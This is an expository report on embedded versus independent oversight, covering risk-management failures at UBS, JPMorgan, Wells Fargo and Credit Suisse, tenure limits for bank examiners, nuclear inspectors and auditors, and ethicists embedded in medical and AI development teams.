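These people had the detachment that separation should provide, but it wasn't enough. UBS had several finders but no judge who had to answer them. The researchers could publish, but nobody in risk control had to explain why the bank's limits didn't reflect their findings. Requiring the head of risk to reply in writing to such research would have taken little effort, though it would not have guaranteed a better reply, since he too believed in the ratings.

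UBS's separate risk staff had once got further by visiting the traders. According to the journalist Haessig, risk managers from the bank's Zurich headquarters spent nine days in the spring of 2002 examining its growing trades in US mortgage securities. They went to New York, questioned the traders and wrote a report meant to alarm senior management. Those positions were not the CDOs of 2007, so a similar visit might not have prevented the later losses. But the episode is an example of a separate team collecting its own information instead of waiting for a data feed.

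The independence of risk control at the top of UBS was also doubtful. FinanceAsia reported that Ethos, a Swiss shareholder group, wanted to know how the chairman's office could act as a risk controller when the chairman, Marcel Ospel, also actively supported major client deals. A risk manager who objected to such a deal might eventually have had to appeal to someone who supported it.

### JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office

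JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed $350 billion of deposits that the bank did not need for lending. In 2012 its London traders lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The trades were so large that they disturbed the whole market, and the press attributed them to the "London Whale".

The office had its own risk staff. Their most senior member, Peter Weiland, had long reported to the head of the office, Ina Drew, and only secondarily to the bank's central risk department. The office's finance chief similarly had what CFO magazine called "dotted line" reporting to the bank's chief financial officer. The office did not get its own chief risk officer until January 2012, when the trades were already growing.

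These people had plenty of information. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the office breached its risk limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. In February, one risk measure put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion, which Weiland dismissed as "garbage" instead of investigating.

When the trades pushed value at risk over its limit in January, senior executives outside the office agreed to raise the limit temporarily. A new model then took effect and cut the office's reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The positions were as risky as before, but the traders now had room to add to them. Staff in the central risk organisation had approved the new model, which contained errors. People outside the office, as well as its own risk staff, therefore failed to challenge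 the traders.

JPMorgan's internal task force concluded in its January 2013 report that several senior risk staff in the office did not consider themselves independent enough to ask hard questions or criticise the strategy. This is closer to fear than to adopting the business's views, so a different boss might have helped. But Weiland's reaction to the $6.3 billion figure suggests that he sincerely thought the measure was wrong, so the same team may have had both problems.

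The embedded risk managers at JP Morgan Private Bank also had two reporting lines, so a second line evidently doesn't have the same effect everywhere, even within one group. The task force thought the investment office's risk team also had too few people with the right skills. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) adds that scrutiny had not kept up as the portfolio became more complex. Nobody had extended the investment bank's controls on ordinary trading to the office.

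Risk staff also faced problems they had not created. Traders hid losses for months by choosing favourable values for their positions. The portfolio's purpose was also unclear, so it was hard to say whether a new trade reduced or increased the bank's risk. Even an independent risk manager would have struggled to set a sensible limit on a hedge without knowing what it was hedging.

### Wells Fargo's Community Bank

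Wells Fargo's risk staff failed to protect customers. To meet sales targets, employees of the Community Bank, which ran Wells Fargo's branches, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. By the time regulators announced penalties in September 2016, Wells Fargo had dismissed about 5,300 employees for such practices over roughly five years.

The Community Bank's group risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, worked in the business and reported to its head, Carrie Tolstedt. In their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), Wells Fargo's independent directors concluded that both women had resisted scrutiny from outside the division and hindered efforts to bring the problem to the board, partly by withholding how many employees the bank had dismissed.

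Of the four cases, Wells Fargo is the clearest example of information that never left the business unit. Thousands of dismissals are hard to miss, so the failure came when whoever noticed them had to report them. A board that relies on a business unit's own risk officer for bad news can hear it only from someone whose report could embarrass her boss.

The evidence doesn't establish what the people involved believed. Some executives were reassured that only about 1% of branch staff were dismissed each year, which they took to mean that controls were catching a few bad employees. The figure was equally consistent with sales targets that honest staff couldn't meet. A reviewer from another division might have asked why the dismissals continued year after year.

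Wells Fargo did have reviewers outside its businesses. But it gave those businesses great freedom, with the slogan "run it like you own it", and the central risk department had so little authority over them that its head had to rely largely on persuasion. The legal department, human resources and internal audit each handled their own share of the misconduct cases, often one employee or lawsuit at a time, and did not identify the wider pattern. At UBS, too, no one outside the business had both full information and the power to act on it.

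Wells Fargo later moved risk staff from its business units into the central department. It also abolished the branches' product sales goals, which the directors had identified as a root cause. If misconduct then fell, it would be very hard to tell how much of the drop came from the new reporting lines. Branch employees who no longer have to sell eight products to each household have much less reason to fake a customer's consent, regardless of who the risk officer reports to.

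Regulators also held individuals responsible. In January 2025 the OCC banned Russ Anderson from the industry and ordered her to pay $10 million. She had contested the charges and could appeal to a federal court. The OCC also ordered the bank's former chief auditor to pay $7 million and another senior auditor to pay $1.5 million. The auditors belonged to the third line, the most separate part of a bank's controls, so the regulator did not blame only the embedded risk officer.

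### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion in 2021 when Archegos Capital Management, which invested the fortune of the American trader Bill Hwang, could not pay what it owed. The bank's prime services business, which finances and carries out trades for hedge funds and similar clients, had let Archegos make very large bets on a few companies' shares with little margin, a deposit against losses.

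The margin was also poorly matched to the risk. Credit Suisse fixed much of it when a trade began, on average at about 7.5% of the trade's value, so it covered a smaller share of the bank's exposure as Archegos's shares rose. For example, if Archegos deposited $7.5 million against $100 million of shares and their price doubled, the same deposit would cover only 3.75% of the $200 million position.

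Two teams at Credit Suisse should have dealt with the risk from its client Archegos. A risk team inside prime services set the margins and monitored the client, while a separate credit risk department oversaw the bank's exposure from outside that business. The law firm Paul, Weiss examined both teams in its *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), written for a committee of the bank's board.

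The in-business team was close to the client as well as to the business. One of its senior managers had previously worked in sales, managing the bank's relationship with Archegos. He was then supposed to demand more money from a client whose goodwill it had been his job to keep. The Basel Committee warns against this kind of move in its guidance. He presumably knew Archegos better than a newcomer would have, which makes the appointment easier to understand.

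Both teams knew that Archegos was over its limits. During 2020 the bank's estimate of its potential exposure to Archegos rose to more than ten times the limit. The in-business team drew up new terms under which margins would rise with the risk, and sent them to Archegos in February 2021. Archegos put off discussing them, and the team gave it more time. In March the bank returned about $2.4 billion of margin to Archegos as the shares in the client's portfolio rose. Archegos defaulted before the end of the month.

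Paul, Weiss found no fraud by the bank's staff and blamed a failure of management and controls in both the first and second lines. The separate credit risk staff had seen the breaches, discussed them and asked for improvements, but had not forced the business to act or made sure that top executives knew. The bank earned only about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, so its patience is hard to explain by profit alone. Each week of delay may have seemed reasonable to people who had to ask for money politely and had never seen this client fail to pay.

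Credit Suisse's risk teams had lost experienced people, and cost-cutting had left them short of resources. *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, a later review by FINMA, the supervisor that replaced the Banking Commission, treats risk management as one of several problem areas at the bank, along with strategy, governance and pay. Taking the former salesman off the Archegos account would have removed one conflict of interest, but the credit risk department would still have needed more authority and more experienced staff.

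### How much to learn from failures

Investigators study banks only after something has gone wrong, so their reports can't show how often an arrangement works. Suppose 160 of 200 banks embed some of their risk staff, 40 do not, and 5% of each group suffers a disaster. Investigators would then examine ten banks, eight of them with embedded staff. Someone who read all ten reports might easily blame embedding, even though the disaster rate was the same in both groups.

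Inquiries into losses don't examine trading desks where an embedded risk manager prevented one. The few comparisons with successful banks complicate the lessons of these inquiries. *Reporting for duty* quotes a group chief risk officer who reported to his bank's finance director and said that it was "largely irrelevant" where he reported, so long as he sat on the main management board and his colleagues listened to him. The article also cites Goldman Sachs, which had then written down only $3 billion on subprime, as a reason to question whether reporting lines explain good risk management. Chief risk officers are hardly neutral judges of their own independence, and one successful bank proves little, but inquiries into failures would not have found either example.

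Knowing the outcome also changes which facts seem important. The $6.3 billion estimate at JPMorgan, a measure of what might happen in an extreme year, stands out because the bank went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, but the match is partly luck. Judging whether Weiland was wrong to dismiss it would require knowing how often the same measure had raised false alarms. Likewise, UBS's researchers and auditors must have warned about many things between 2005 and 2007, but an investigator who starts from a subprime loss will naturally collect the warnings about subprime.

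A bank's own assessment can change quickly too. On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan disclosed a loss of about $2 billion and stated that its disclosure controls had been effective at the end of the previous quarter. The loss then grew to nearly $6 billion, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission was unusually open about this difficulty and repeatedly described UBS's errors as visible "in retrospect". It even thought some of the decisions that led the bank in the wrong direction had been justified at the time.

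Insiders with interests of their own produced the UBS and JPMorgan reports. UBS's general counsel and internal audit department prepared its account with help from two law firms and PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*, so the internal auditors were reviewing events in which they had taken part. A member of JPMorgan's top management led its task force, and Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, called the result an "inside job" that was gentle on the chief executive, Jamie Dimon. The task force did write that Dimon could have more thoroughly tested what his staff told him.

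Outside investigators don't entirely solve the problem. The Banking Commission had supervised UBS and missed the danger, and it based its inquiry on answers that UBS had prepared, so its agreement with the bank about the causes was not independent confirmation. JPMorgan Chase pointed out in a filing that many of the measures regulators ordered matched those its own reviews had recommended. The regulators may have confirmed the bank's diagnosis independently or simply adopted it.

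The Senate's investigation has the best evidence of what people thought at the time. Its staff reviewed or transcribed over 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, many of them from before anyone knew how the trades would end. A recording of a risk manager accepting a trader's explanation in February is better evidence than his memory of it in October, after he has lost his job. But several former employees in London refused interviews, and the Senate could not compel them because they lived abroad.

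Post-mortems are most useful for showing that something is possible. The UBS case disproves the claim that a separate department will always see what traders miss, and the other three cases disprove the claim that risk staff who know about a problem will report it and get it fixed. To find out how common such failures are, a supervisor could choose twenty trading desks at random each year, including profitable ones, and examine their risk decisions as thoroughly as the Senate examined JPMorgan's. The investigators should judge each decision before learning whether the trade made money.

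## Rotation and tenure limits for examiners, inspectors and auditors

The largest American banks also have government supervisors, some of whom work inside the bank every day. Like embedded risk managers, they can grow attached to the bank, although it can't dismiss them or set their pay. Their agencies rely mainly on tenure limits, which restrict how long an examiner may stay with one bank. These are meant to limit her attachment while preserving the benefit of what she learns on site. Nuclear regulators and accounting bodies have similar limits. Some also impose a cooling-off period, during which a reviewer may not return to the organisation she reviewed, or may not take a job there.

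### Examiners stationed inside large banks

According to an old OCC handbook, the agency assigns examiners full time to the largest institutions because of their vast scope. These examiners can look at their bank's internal data at any time and talk to its managers in person.

In 2009 the president of the New York Fed, Bill Dudley, asked David Beim of Columbia Business School to study systemic risk, as Beim (2014) told the Senate. Beim interviewed New York Fed staff and concluded that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks and that employees were afraid to speak up. Some staff thought a friendly manner would get them more information. One supervisor said he had seen "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

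That remark is only one person's impression, but it raises a doubt about tenure limits. If a new examiner becomes deferential within three weeks, a five-year limit comes far too late. She may also have picked up the attitude from her colleagues rather than the bank, in which case moving her to another team with the same habits would do little good.

In 2013 the OCC invited five current and former officials from Australia, Canada, Singapore and the International Monetary Fund to review its work. They spent just over a week on site, read examination papers, and met OCC staff, another US regulator and the managers of two large banks. OCC (2013) found that examiners who worked in a bank's offices communicated well with the bank but too little with examiners at other banks. Many examiners below the most senior posts had stayed with one bank for years, and the team worried that they might "get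 stale" and grow too familiar with middle managers.

The team also pointed out that examiners who know only one bank may assume its controls are adequate because they have nothing to compare them with. Staying longer at one bank can therefore make an examiner less able to judge its controls, even if she remains independent. Similarly, a risk manager who has only worked on the bond desk might think that three weeks is a normal time to sell a large position.

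The reviewers recommended moving most resident examiners to shared OCC offices and rotating all examination staff. They wanted the agency to stagger the moves so that a bank's senior examiners didn't all leave together. Bankers told them that changing the lead examiner could be disruptive but was still worthwhile.

These recommendations rest more on professional judgement than on measured results. The OCC chose reviewers from countries whose large banks had come through the financial crisis well, and the reviewers recommended practices from their own agencies. Those banks may have done well for reasons other than these practices. The reviewers noted that some large US banks had more than 100 dedicated examiners from three agencies, while some other major countries managed with fewer than ten per bank. They knew of no evidence that supervision keeps improving in proportion to the number of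 examiners.

### How the plan to move examiners out ended

OCC (2014) promised to rotate large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks, and to reduce the number working on site at the banks over time. Many of those moved off site would join a group of specialists who compared risks across banks, and the group would grow from 21 people to 100.

Two years later the OCC invited another review, and three of the five reviewers had written the first. According to OCC (2016), a larger share of large-bank staff now worked in OCC offices, but mainly because the specialist group had grown. Most examiners assigned to a single large bank still worked at that bank. The new rotation policy covered only staff outside the union's bargaining unit. It let them change jobs within a bank team, so it did not meet the reviewers' main aim of giving them experience of other banks.

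In December 2017 Joseph Otting, a former banker and the new head of the OCC, cancelled the plan to move examiners out of big banks. American Banker's *New OCC head scraps plan to move big bank examiners off site* reports that he called it impractical and cited regular rotation as one of the agency's protections against capture. PYMNTS's *Otting Reverses Policy And Lets Bank Examiners Stay* gives the cost of separate offices as the reason. Financial Advisor's *Plan to stop banks from seducing regulators dies under Trump* reports that the New York Fed had a similar plan for most of its roughly 200 in-house examiners, but few had moved by then.

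Rotation was a weaker substitute than Otting's statement implied. As of August 2018, the OCC's policy covered 23.2% of the staff in its large-bank division. They were the managers who made day-to-day supervisory decisions, the people a bank would most want to influence. But the policy left out most of the examiners who gathered the information.

### What the Government Accountability Office found

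The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has reviewed how bank regulators guard against regulatory capture. It based its framework on economic theory about preventing collusion, in the tradition of Tirole's model. Under this framework, an agency can make capture less valuable to the bank, block the inducements a bank might offer, or promote a culture of independence. Rotation makes capture less valuable, because a bank gains less from a friendly examiner if a colleague will soon replace her.

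GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2017) found that the Federal Reserve had not finished its system for managing agency-wide risks, which might limit its ability to manage the risk of regulatory capture. The Fed replied that it was already managing that risk effectively, according to American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture*.

For *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report on the OCC, GAO interviewed 69 large-bank staff, read the papers from three examinations and analysed seven years of conflict-of-interest records. It found that examination teams did not have to record the internal discussions behind important decisions and had to delete drafts of key documents. An outsider could therefore see what a team had decided, but not whether someone had softened the decision before it was final.

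Examiners could also make informal recommendations, which a bank was free to ignore, instead of issuing a formal "Matter Requiring Attention". GAO wanted the OCC to track these recommendations, partly because some bankers earned bonuses for avoiding formal findings. The OCC refused because it did not expect banks to act on them. It also argued that recording every discussion would leave less time for supervision. That objection is fair, but it is a much weaker reason not to keep drafts that already exist.

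When examiners left to work for a bank they had recently examined, the OCC was supposed to review their last year of work on it. Such a review could expose what an examiner had hidden, as a loan officer's successor could at the Argentine bank. From 2015 to 2017, departing staff submitted 86 questionnaires about jobs at banks. GAO found three cases in which the OCC did no review even though the person had worked on the bank's supervision within a year of joining it.

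The OCC's risk office judged the danger of capture by the tone of press coverage and compliance with the rotation rules. Neither measure would show whether examiners had become lenient. The office also did not formally analyze the decision to leave examiners inside the banks. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations.

GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2020) found that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, had policies for all three of GAO's aims. But according to regreport.info's *Report outlines risks of 'regulatory capture' related to documentation* (2020), the agency did not collect information about where departing examiners were going to work, so it couldn't easily tell whose papers to review.

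After several banks failed in 2023, GAO interviewed 109 examiners at three agencies. GAO (2024) recommended that the FDIC rotate its case managers for large banks, who oversee a bank's supervision from one examination to the next, but the FDIC disagreed. According to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, examiners described potentially inappropriate informal meetings between case managers and bankers. Several also said that managers had overruled examiners' assessments without consulting them or giving adequate reasons.

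Moving case managers out of the bank would not solve this problem, because they don't always work on site and can become attached to the bank through years of meetings and telephone calls. The examiners' accounts do not establish that long service caused the interference, though, since a manager may also overrule staff because she is timid or thinks they are wrong.

The FDIC rotates the examiners in charge of large banks and doesn't let anyone lead more than two consecutive examinations of the same small bank. It had no such rule for case managers when GAO reviewed it, although the OCC and the Fed require people in comparable posts to rotate every five years. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported in June that the FDIC had still not adopted GAO's recommendation on this. Federal law separately bars senior examiners from working for a bank they have recently overseen until a year after they leave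 the agency.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing resident inspectors at nuclear plants in the late 1970s. A site typically has two. They visit the control room, read operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and are the agency's first source of information when something goes wrong. They work for an NRC regional office, which also sends specialists to inspect particular systems.

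The NRC has traditionally limited an inspector to seven years at one site. It also restricts inspectors' investments in the industry and their social ties with plant staff. Regional managers visit to watch inspectors work, so they check the inspector as well as the plant. Few banks check their embedded risk staff this way. But a manager who visits for a few days may have trouble judging what an inspector has stopped noticing.

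Inspectors on site don't always catch serious problems, as happened at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. In its own review, the NRC found that its staff had known about some warning signs without recognising their importance, and it criticised gaps in inspector staffing at the site. Stricter tenure limits could make such gaps more common, because inspectors would leave more often and their posts may stand empty. Each replacement would also have to learn the plant.

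### Audit partners

The audit partner rules have longer cooling-off periods. Under US securities rules from 2003, the lead partner on a listed company's audit and the partner who reviews the lead partner's work must leave after five years and stay away for another five. Other senior partners may stay for seven years and must then stay away for two. Small accounting firms can get an exemption if the audit regulator reviews each of their listed-company audits at least once every three years.

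The international ethics code for accountants, which many countries adopt or adapt, lets a lead partner audit a listed company or similar organisation for seven years before a five-year break. The partner who reviews the audit has the same limit but only a three-year break. The code allows one more year in rare cases, when something unforeseen happens and keeping the same partner is especially important.

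These breaks determine when a partner can return to the client's audit. A separate American rule makes members of the audit team wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client. A long break from the audit gives the partner's successor time to examine the accounts and make corrections, while the wait before joining the client reduces the partner's incentive to please a future employer.

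### Secondment under a written agreement

In a secondment, a reviewer works temporarily at another organisation and keeps a job to return to. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets US federal agencies exchange staff with state and local governments, universities and some non-profit organisations. The programme isn't specifically for reviewers, but its rules are unusually explicit about who controls the secondee.

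Both organisations and the employee sign an agreement describing her duties and supervision before she starts. The organisations negotiate how to divide her pay. An assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. After four continuous years, she must return to her original employer for at least 12 months before another assignment. A federal employee must also agree to return to government work for as long as she was away.

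A bank could use a similar agreement to place a risk manager on the bond desk. The central risk department would pay her and guarantee her next post, and the desk would give her information without controlling her work. The guarantee would matter most if she had refused a profitable trade, since she might otherwise need the head of the desk's help to get another job. But if the desk directs her daily work and writes her only performance review, staying on the central department's payroll gives her little protection.

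### The arrangements compared

| Who | Longest stay | Cooling-off period | Exceptions or gaps | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead OCC examiner at a large bank | 5 years | 1 year before joining the bank | In 2018, rotation covered only managers | Other OCC staff check findings |
| FDIC case manager for a large bank | No limit when GAO reviewed the post | None required by rotation | The agency rejected GAO's recommendation | GAO found no vetting procedure for large-bank findings |
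| NRC resident inspector | 7 years | General federal rules on later employment | Posts can stand empty | Regional specialists and managers |
| Lead audit partner, US listed company | 5 years | 5 years before returning | Some small firms | Another partner |
| Lead audit partner, international code | 7 years | 5 years before returning | 1 extra year in rare cases | Another partner |
| Secondee under the US programme | 2 years, or 4 with an extension | 1 year after 4 continuous years | Terms vary by agreement | None required |

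Nobody seems to have tested whether the OCC's five-year rule or the NRC's seven-year limit makes reviewers more accurate or more willing to object. GAO compared the agencies' policies with its framework and interviewed their staff, but did not measure whether rotation changed supervisory decisions. Researchers have studied audit partner rotation more, with mixed results. These studies compare audits before and after a change of partner, so they don't show that five years is better than seven, or that a partner should stay away for five years instead of three.

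The OCC's 2014 plan could have provided a rough test of rotation, because it would have rotated examiners only in cities with several large banks. Researchers could have checked whether formal findings in those cities rose relative to findings at large banks elsewhere, and whether the extra findings predicted later losses.

### The cost of starting again

A reviewer who needs one year to learn a site spends a fifth of her posting learning if the limit is five years, and a seventh if it is seven. A longer limit reduces this share but gives her more time to become attached to the site.

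The following illustration uses invented numbers. A reviewer catches 20% of a site's problems in her first year and 40% in her second. After that, her rate falls each year as she becomes more attached or less attentive. The last two columns show the average share of problems she catches over the whole posting.

| Tenure limit | Share of posting spent learning | Average caught if her rate falls 1 point a year | Average caught if it falls 3 points a year |
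|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 33.0% | 32.3% |
| 5 years | 20% | 34.8% | 32.4% |
| 7 years | 14% | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| 10 years | 10% | 34.4% | 27.2% |

The choice between five, seven and ten years hardly matters if a reviewer's rate falls slowly, but if it falls quickly, she does noticeably worse under a ten-year limit than under a five-year one. An agency should extend her posting only while her next year would be better than her average so far. Applying this rule requires knowing how fast reviewers' rates fall, which nobody has measured for resident examiners or inspectors. The numbers are also based on the assumption that a newcomer is always worse than someone in her second year, though the restaurant inspections suggest that a newcomer's fresh perspective can partly make up for what she doesn't know.

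Overlapping postings can keep an experienced reviewer on site at all times. If each reviewer spends her first year beside her predecessor and may stay five years in total, a new one must arrive every four years. The site then needs 1.25 reviewers on average, 25% more than with no overlap. A two-month overlap requires only about 3% more staff, but the new reviewer learns less from her predecessor.

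A site with two reviewers can avoid most of this problem without extra staff by starting them two and a half years apart, so that at least one always knows the site. If both start on the same day, neither knows the site well for one year in every five. The bank could assign two risk managers to the bond desk on this staggered schedule and have each cover another desk as well.

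## Ethicists embedded in medical and AI development teams

A team that builds a medical device usually faces an ethics committee when it wants to test the device on patients. By then the team has chosen its data, its software and often the problem it wants to solve, and changing any of these is expensive. Embedded ethics means placing an ethicist in the team from the start. Like an embedded risk manager, the ethicist learns early what the team is planning, but may come to share its hopes for the product.

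In *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (2020), McLennan, Fiske and colleagues proposed embedding ethicists in development teams for AI in general. In *Embedded ethics* (2022), they worked out the details for medical AI, where mistakes can harm people who are already ill. They cite an algorithm that affected millions of patients and turned out to have a significant racial bias.

### What the ethicist does and who decides

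McLennan and colleagues want the ethicist to work with the team from the first plans until the product is in use. Ideally, she is a dedicated member of the team. If the team can't afford that, an ethicist who works elsewhere can regularly join its development meetings, in person or online. They think it is not enough for developers to call her when they notice an ethical problem, since developers may overlook some problems.

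In meetings, an embedded ethicist asks what the device is for, who will benefit, whom it could harm and whether the data are biased. She explains which ethical theory she is using and why it suits the project, and offers several defensible options instead of a ruling. McLennan and colleagues give the example of Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, a bioengineering centre, where she attended laboratory meetings, co-wrote papers and helped to draft research protocols.

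McLennan and colleagues do not specify how much power the ethicist should have. They say the lead developer could keep the final decision or the team could share it, but everyone should know which from the beginning. The team should also agree on a procedure for handling disagreements. They do not want the ethicist to govern the project, because they believe developers talk openly only to someone without that authority. The health physicists who oversaw radioactive materials in university laboratories are a counterexample, because they enforced legal requirements and scientists still told them a great deal.

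Who should pay embedded ethicists is also unsettled. McLennan and colleagues suggest using public money for pilot projects in universities, and expect companies to pay once they see that an ethicist can prevent expensive scandals. But an ethicist on the company's payroll would have the same conflict of interest as a risk manager whose bonus depends on the head of the trading desk.

### From a question to a design change

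The group at the Technical University of Munich has tried its approach in seven health projects since 2019. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) describes these projects and nine methods used in them, including interviews, workshops and checks for bias. It recommends at least one full-time post throughout a project.

In METHAD, one of the seven, a team of two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor built software to advise on moral dilemmas that often arise in hospitals, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. They chose a moral framework, identified the facts that mattered, built a model and trained it on clinical cases.

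One question was what the software might be unable to take into account. If developers leave out a fact, the screen has no box for it, so a doctor can't enter it later. Checking the existing data for bias may not reveal the gap, because the fact isn't in the data. Willem and colleagues therefore prefer to list every factor that could matter, since removing a useless one is easier than discovering that an important one is missing.

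Quality of life after treatment was one such factor. Software that considered only life expectancy might recommend a treatment that gave a patient six more months in severe pain. The METHAD team included the relevant factors in its data and gave doctors a place to enter them.

This was a significant design decision, and it was much easier to make before the software existed. But Willem and colleagues don't report what the engineers would have built without an ethicist, and the doctor might have raised quality of life anyway. METHAD was also unusual because its product was ethical advice. Developers of an ordinary diagnostic tool might have been less receptive to an ethicist.

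DR-AI, a project on diagnosing skin conditions and reading medical scans, is closer to ordinary medical AI. The embedded researchers held a workshop on what the project's models were for and what might affect their results. The discussion shaped the limitations section of a joint paper. The team also added a model card, a short summary of a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. This documentation should help later users, but it does not change the model itself.

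The group might have made some of its findings without being embedded. In another project, researchers tested software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays and found that the performance gap between men and women was larger among older patients, which put older women at a particular disadvantage. A separate department could have found this if it had the model and the data.

Other findings depended more on being embedded in the team. In a project on brain implants, embedded researchers studied how neuroscientists dealt with their patients. The researchers noticed that plans for the end of a trial left questions open, such as who would maintain an implant, and worked out who should help write an exit plan. A reviewer who saw only the trial's scientific results could easily have missed these open questions.

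### Twelve weeks of questions in the laboratory

Social scientists were working inside laboratories well before the Munich projects. *Midstream Modulation of Technology* (Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham, 2006) compared technology development to a stream. Upstream, governments and companies decide what research to fund, often before they can know what it will lead to. Downstream, regulators and customers respond to finished products, when it is often too late to change them much. Fisher and colleagues proposed working midstream, where scientists and engineers make everyday choices about how to do the research. They thought researchers had to become aware of these choices before they could make them differently.

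Fisher developed the method during a 33-month study of an engineering laboratory. According to *nanotechnology and society*, a web page about the work, he and Mahajan tried only to make the researchers aware that they could change their decisions, not to get them to do so. One researcher still changed several decisions.

In the resulting method, Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), the visitor repeatedly asks the same four questions. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes them as a grid. Suppose a researcher has leftover nanoparticles, extremely small particles whose effects on the environment may be uncertain. The visitor asks the researcher what she has to decide, what she should consider, what else she could do and what would probably happen as a result. At first she may mention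 only cost and the laboratory's rules, but some weeks later she may also mention the people who handle the city's rubbish.

A STIR visitor must not suggest values or answers. Banks expect risk staff to challenge decisions, but a STIR visitor who thinks a decision is reckless can only keep asking about it. *Integrating Value Considerations in the Decision Making for the Design of Biorefineries* contrasts this approach with value-sensitive design, which tries to steer the outcome.

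The Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR) project planned for ten doctoral students to each spend time in two laboratories that did similar research in different places, usually different countries (Fisher and Guston, *STIR*, 2012). The US National Science Foundation gave the project $543,030 between 2009 and 2014, according to Arizona Board of Regents' *Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR)*, so the students presumably did not depend on the laboratories for money.

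Many scientists at first denied making any decisions. Some feared that the visitor had come to enforce unhelpful rules about ethics. One environmental engineer said that discussing how he disposed of nanomaterials was a waste of time, and he dismissed the public's possible concerns. Soon afterwards he stopped putting the materials in the municipal rubbish and called a laboratory meeting about whether they were hazardous waste. The group couldn't settle the question, and he concluded that such discussions could expose problems in policy even when they didn't change practice.

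In another laboratory, several people started wearing lab coats again after a student asked about safety during a presentation. A researcher elsewhere was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stuck to plates. He had found nothing in tests of the wet cycle. After the idea came up in a STIR session, he switched to testing the dry cycle, and the results were much more revealing.

A year and a half after one study, the laboratory's director said that some of these changes had lasted and others hadn't. He thought a change lasted only if it fitted the graduate student's own reasons for doing the research. A visitor who stays for twelve weeks may therefore have trouble changing practices that matter to the public but not to the student.

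### How often the laboratories changed

The project eventually grew to 30 studies in 13 countries. The students could decide whether to use the four questions. According to Fisher's final report, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, 93% of the studies found that researchers came to see their work differently, 83% recorded more discussion of values, and 66% recorded practical changes. These percentages imply the following counts.

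| Use of the four questions to structure discussions | Studies | Studies that recorded a change in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 11 | 11 |
| Infrequent | 11 | 9 |
| None | 8 | 0 |

This pattern suggests that an embedded visitor needs a regular procedure as well as access to the laboratory. But the students may have used the questions most where scientists already welcomed them. Scientists also change their experiments often, and a student who discusses decisions and alternatives every week will record more of these changes than one who doesn't, even if the questions have no effect.

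Changes in practice did not necessarily make anything safer or fairer. The examples in Fisher's report include a new approach to a failed experiment and a treatment process that became nearly 15 hours shorter. Such benefits help explain why laboratories tolerated the visitors, and a visitor who speeds up the work will probably find it easier to raise an awkward subject later. But these benefits are weak evidence that the visitors reduced risks to anyone outside the laboratory.

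The 2026 study by Yaddanapudi and colleagues followed five early-career researchers on a large German COVID-19 project through 12 weekly sessions, though one dropped out after five weeks for lack of time. Most of the changes were in what the other four noticed or felt. One, who had first described talking to the public as time taken from the laboratory, ended up planning to present results at an open day. Two also changed what they did, one by looking for ways to make a product more cost-effective and the other by redistributing project money within a research group.

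The researchers compared interviews from before and after the sessions. After twelve weeks of discussing science and society, the participants could probably tell which answers would please the researchers. The participant who came to like public speaking had also received kind feedback from the public, which might have caused the change even without the sessions.

After their first session, three of the original five participants had all their sessions online. If the questions worked, this is some evidence that someone outside the team can ask them effectively, provided she does so every week.

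### Absorption, approval and the questions that stop a project

An ethicist who has spent two years helping to design a care robot may come to believe in it. Even if she doesn't, the manufacturer can point to her as proof of its good intentions, a practice critics call "ethics washing". She may also spend all her time improving the robot and never ask whether anyone should build it.

McLennan and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. They cite Jacob Metcalf and colleagues, who warned that companies could absorb ethics into their existing faith in markets and technical solutions. They also accept that a company might ignore ethical concerns that conflict directly with its profits.

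Parts of the method add to the danger. Willem and colleagues encourage ethicists to write papers with the engineers, which brings their findings to technical readers but gives both groups a stake in the project's success. The experiments by Moore and colleagues suggest that arguing for a project can also bias later judgement of it. The Munich researchers also found that technical colleagues often wanted them to do the job of an outside ethics board. An ethicist who agreed would be judging work she had helped to shape. Willem and colleagues advise setting out the ethicist's tasks in a project plan at the start.

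It also matters who makes the final decision. A bank can have an embedded risk manager find problems and a separate department judge them. If the lead developer has the final say, the ethicist has to take the problems she finds to someone who may lose more than she would if the project stopped.

As safeguards, McLennan and colleagues want ethicists to keep their work separate from efforts to make a product more acceptable or marketable, and not to assume that technology is the best answer. They also want teams to report the main ethical issues, the reasoning behind each decision, and any disagreements or unresolved questions. This would help outsiders tell whether an ethicist had objected and been overruled or had never objected. But the reports must respect confidentiality, so a company could leave out the disagreements that matter most.

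They add that regulation, certification or voluntary measures will sometimes be needed to stop embedded ethics from becoming lip service. This reply is sensible, but it is also a concession that an ethicist inside the team can't do the job alone.

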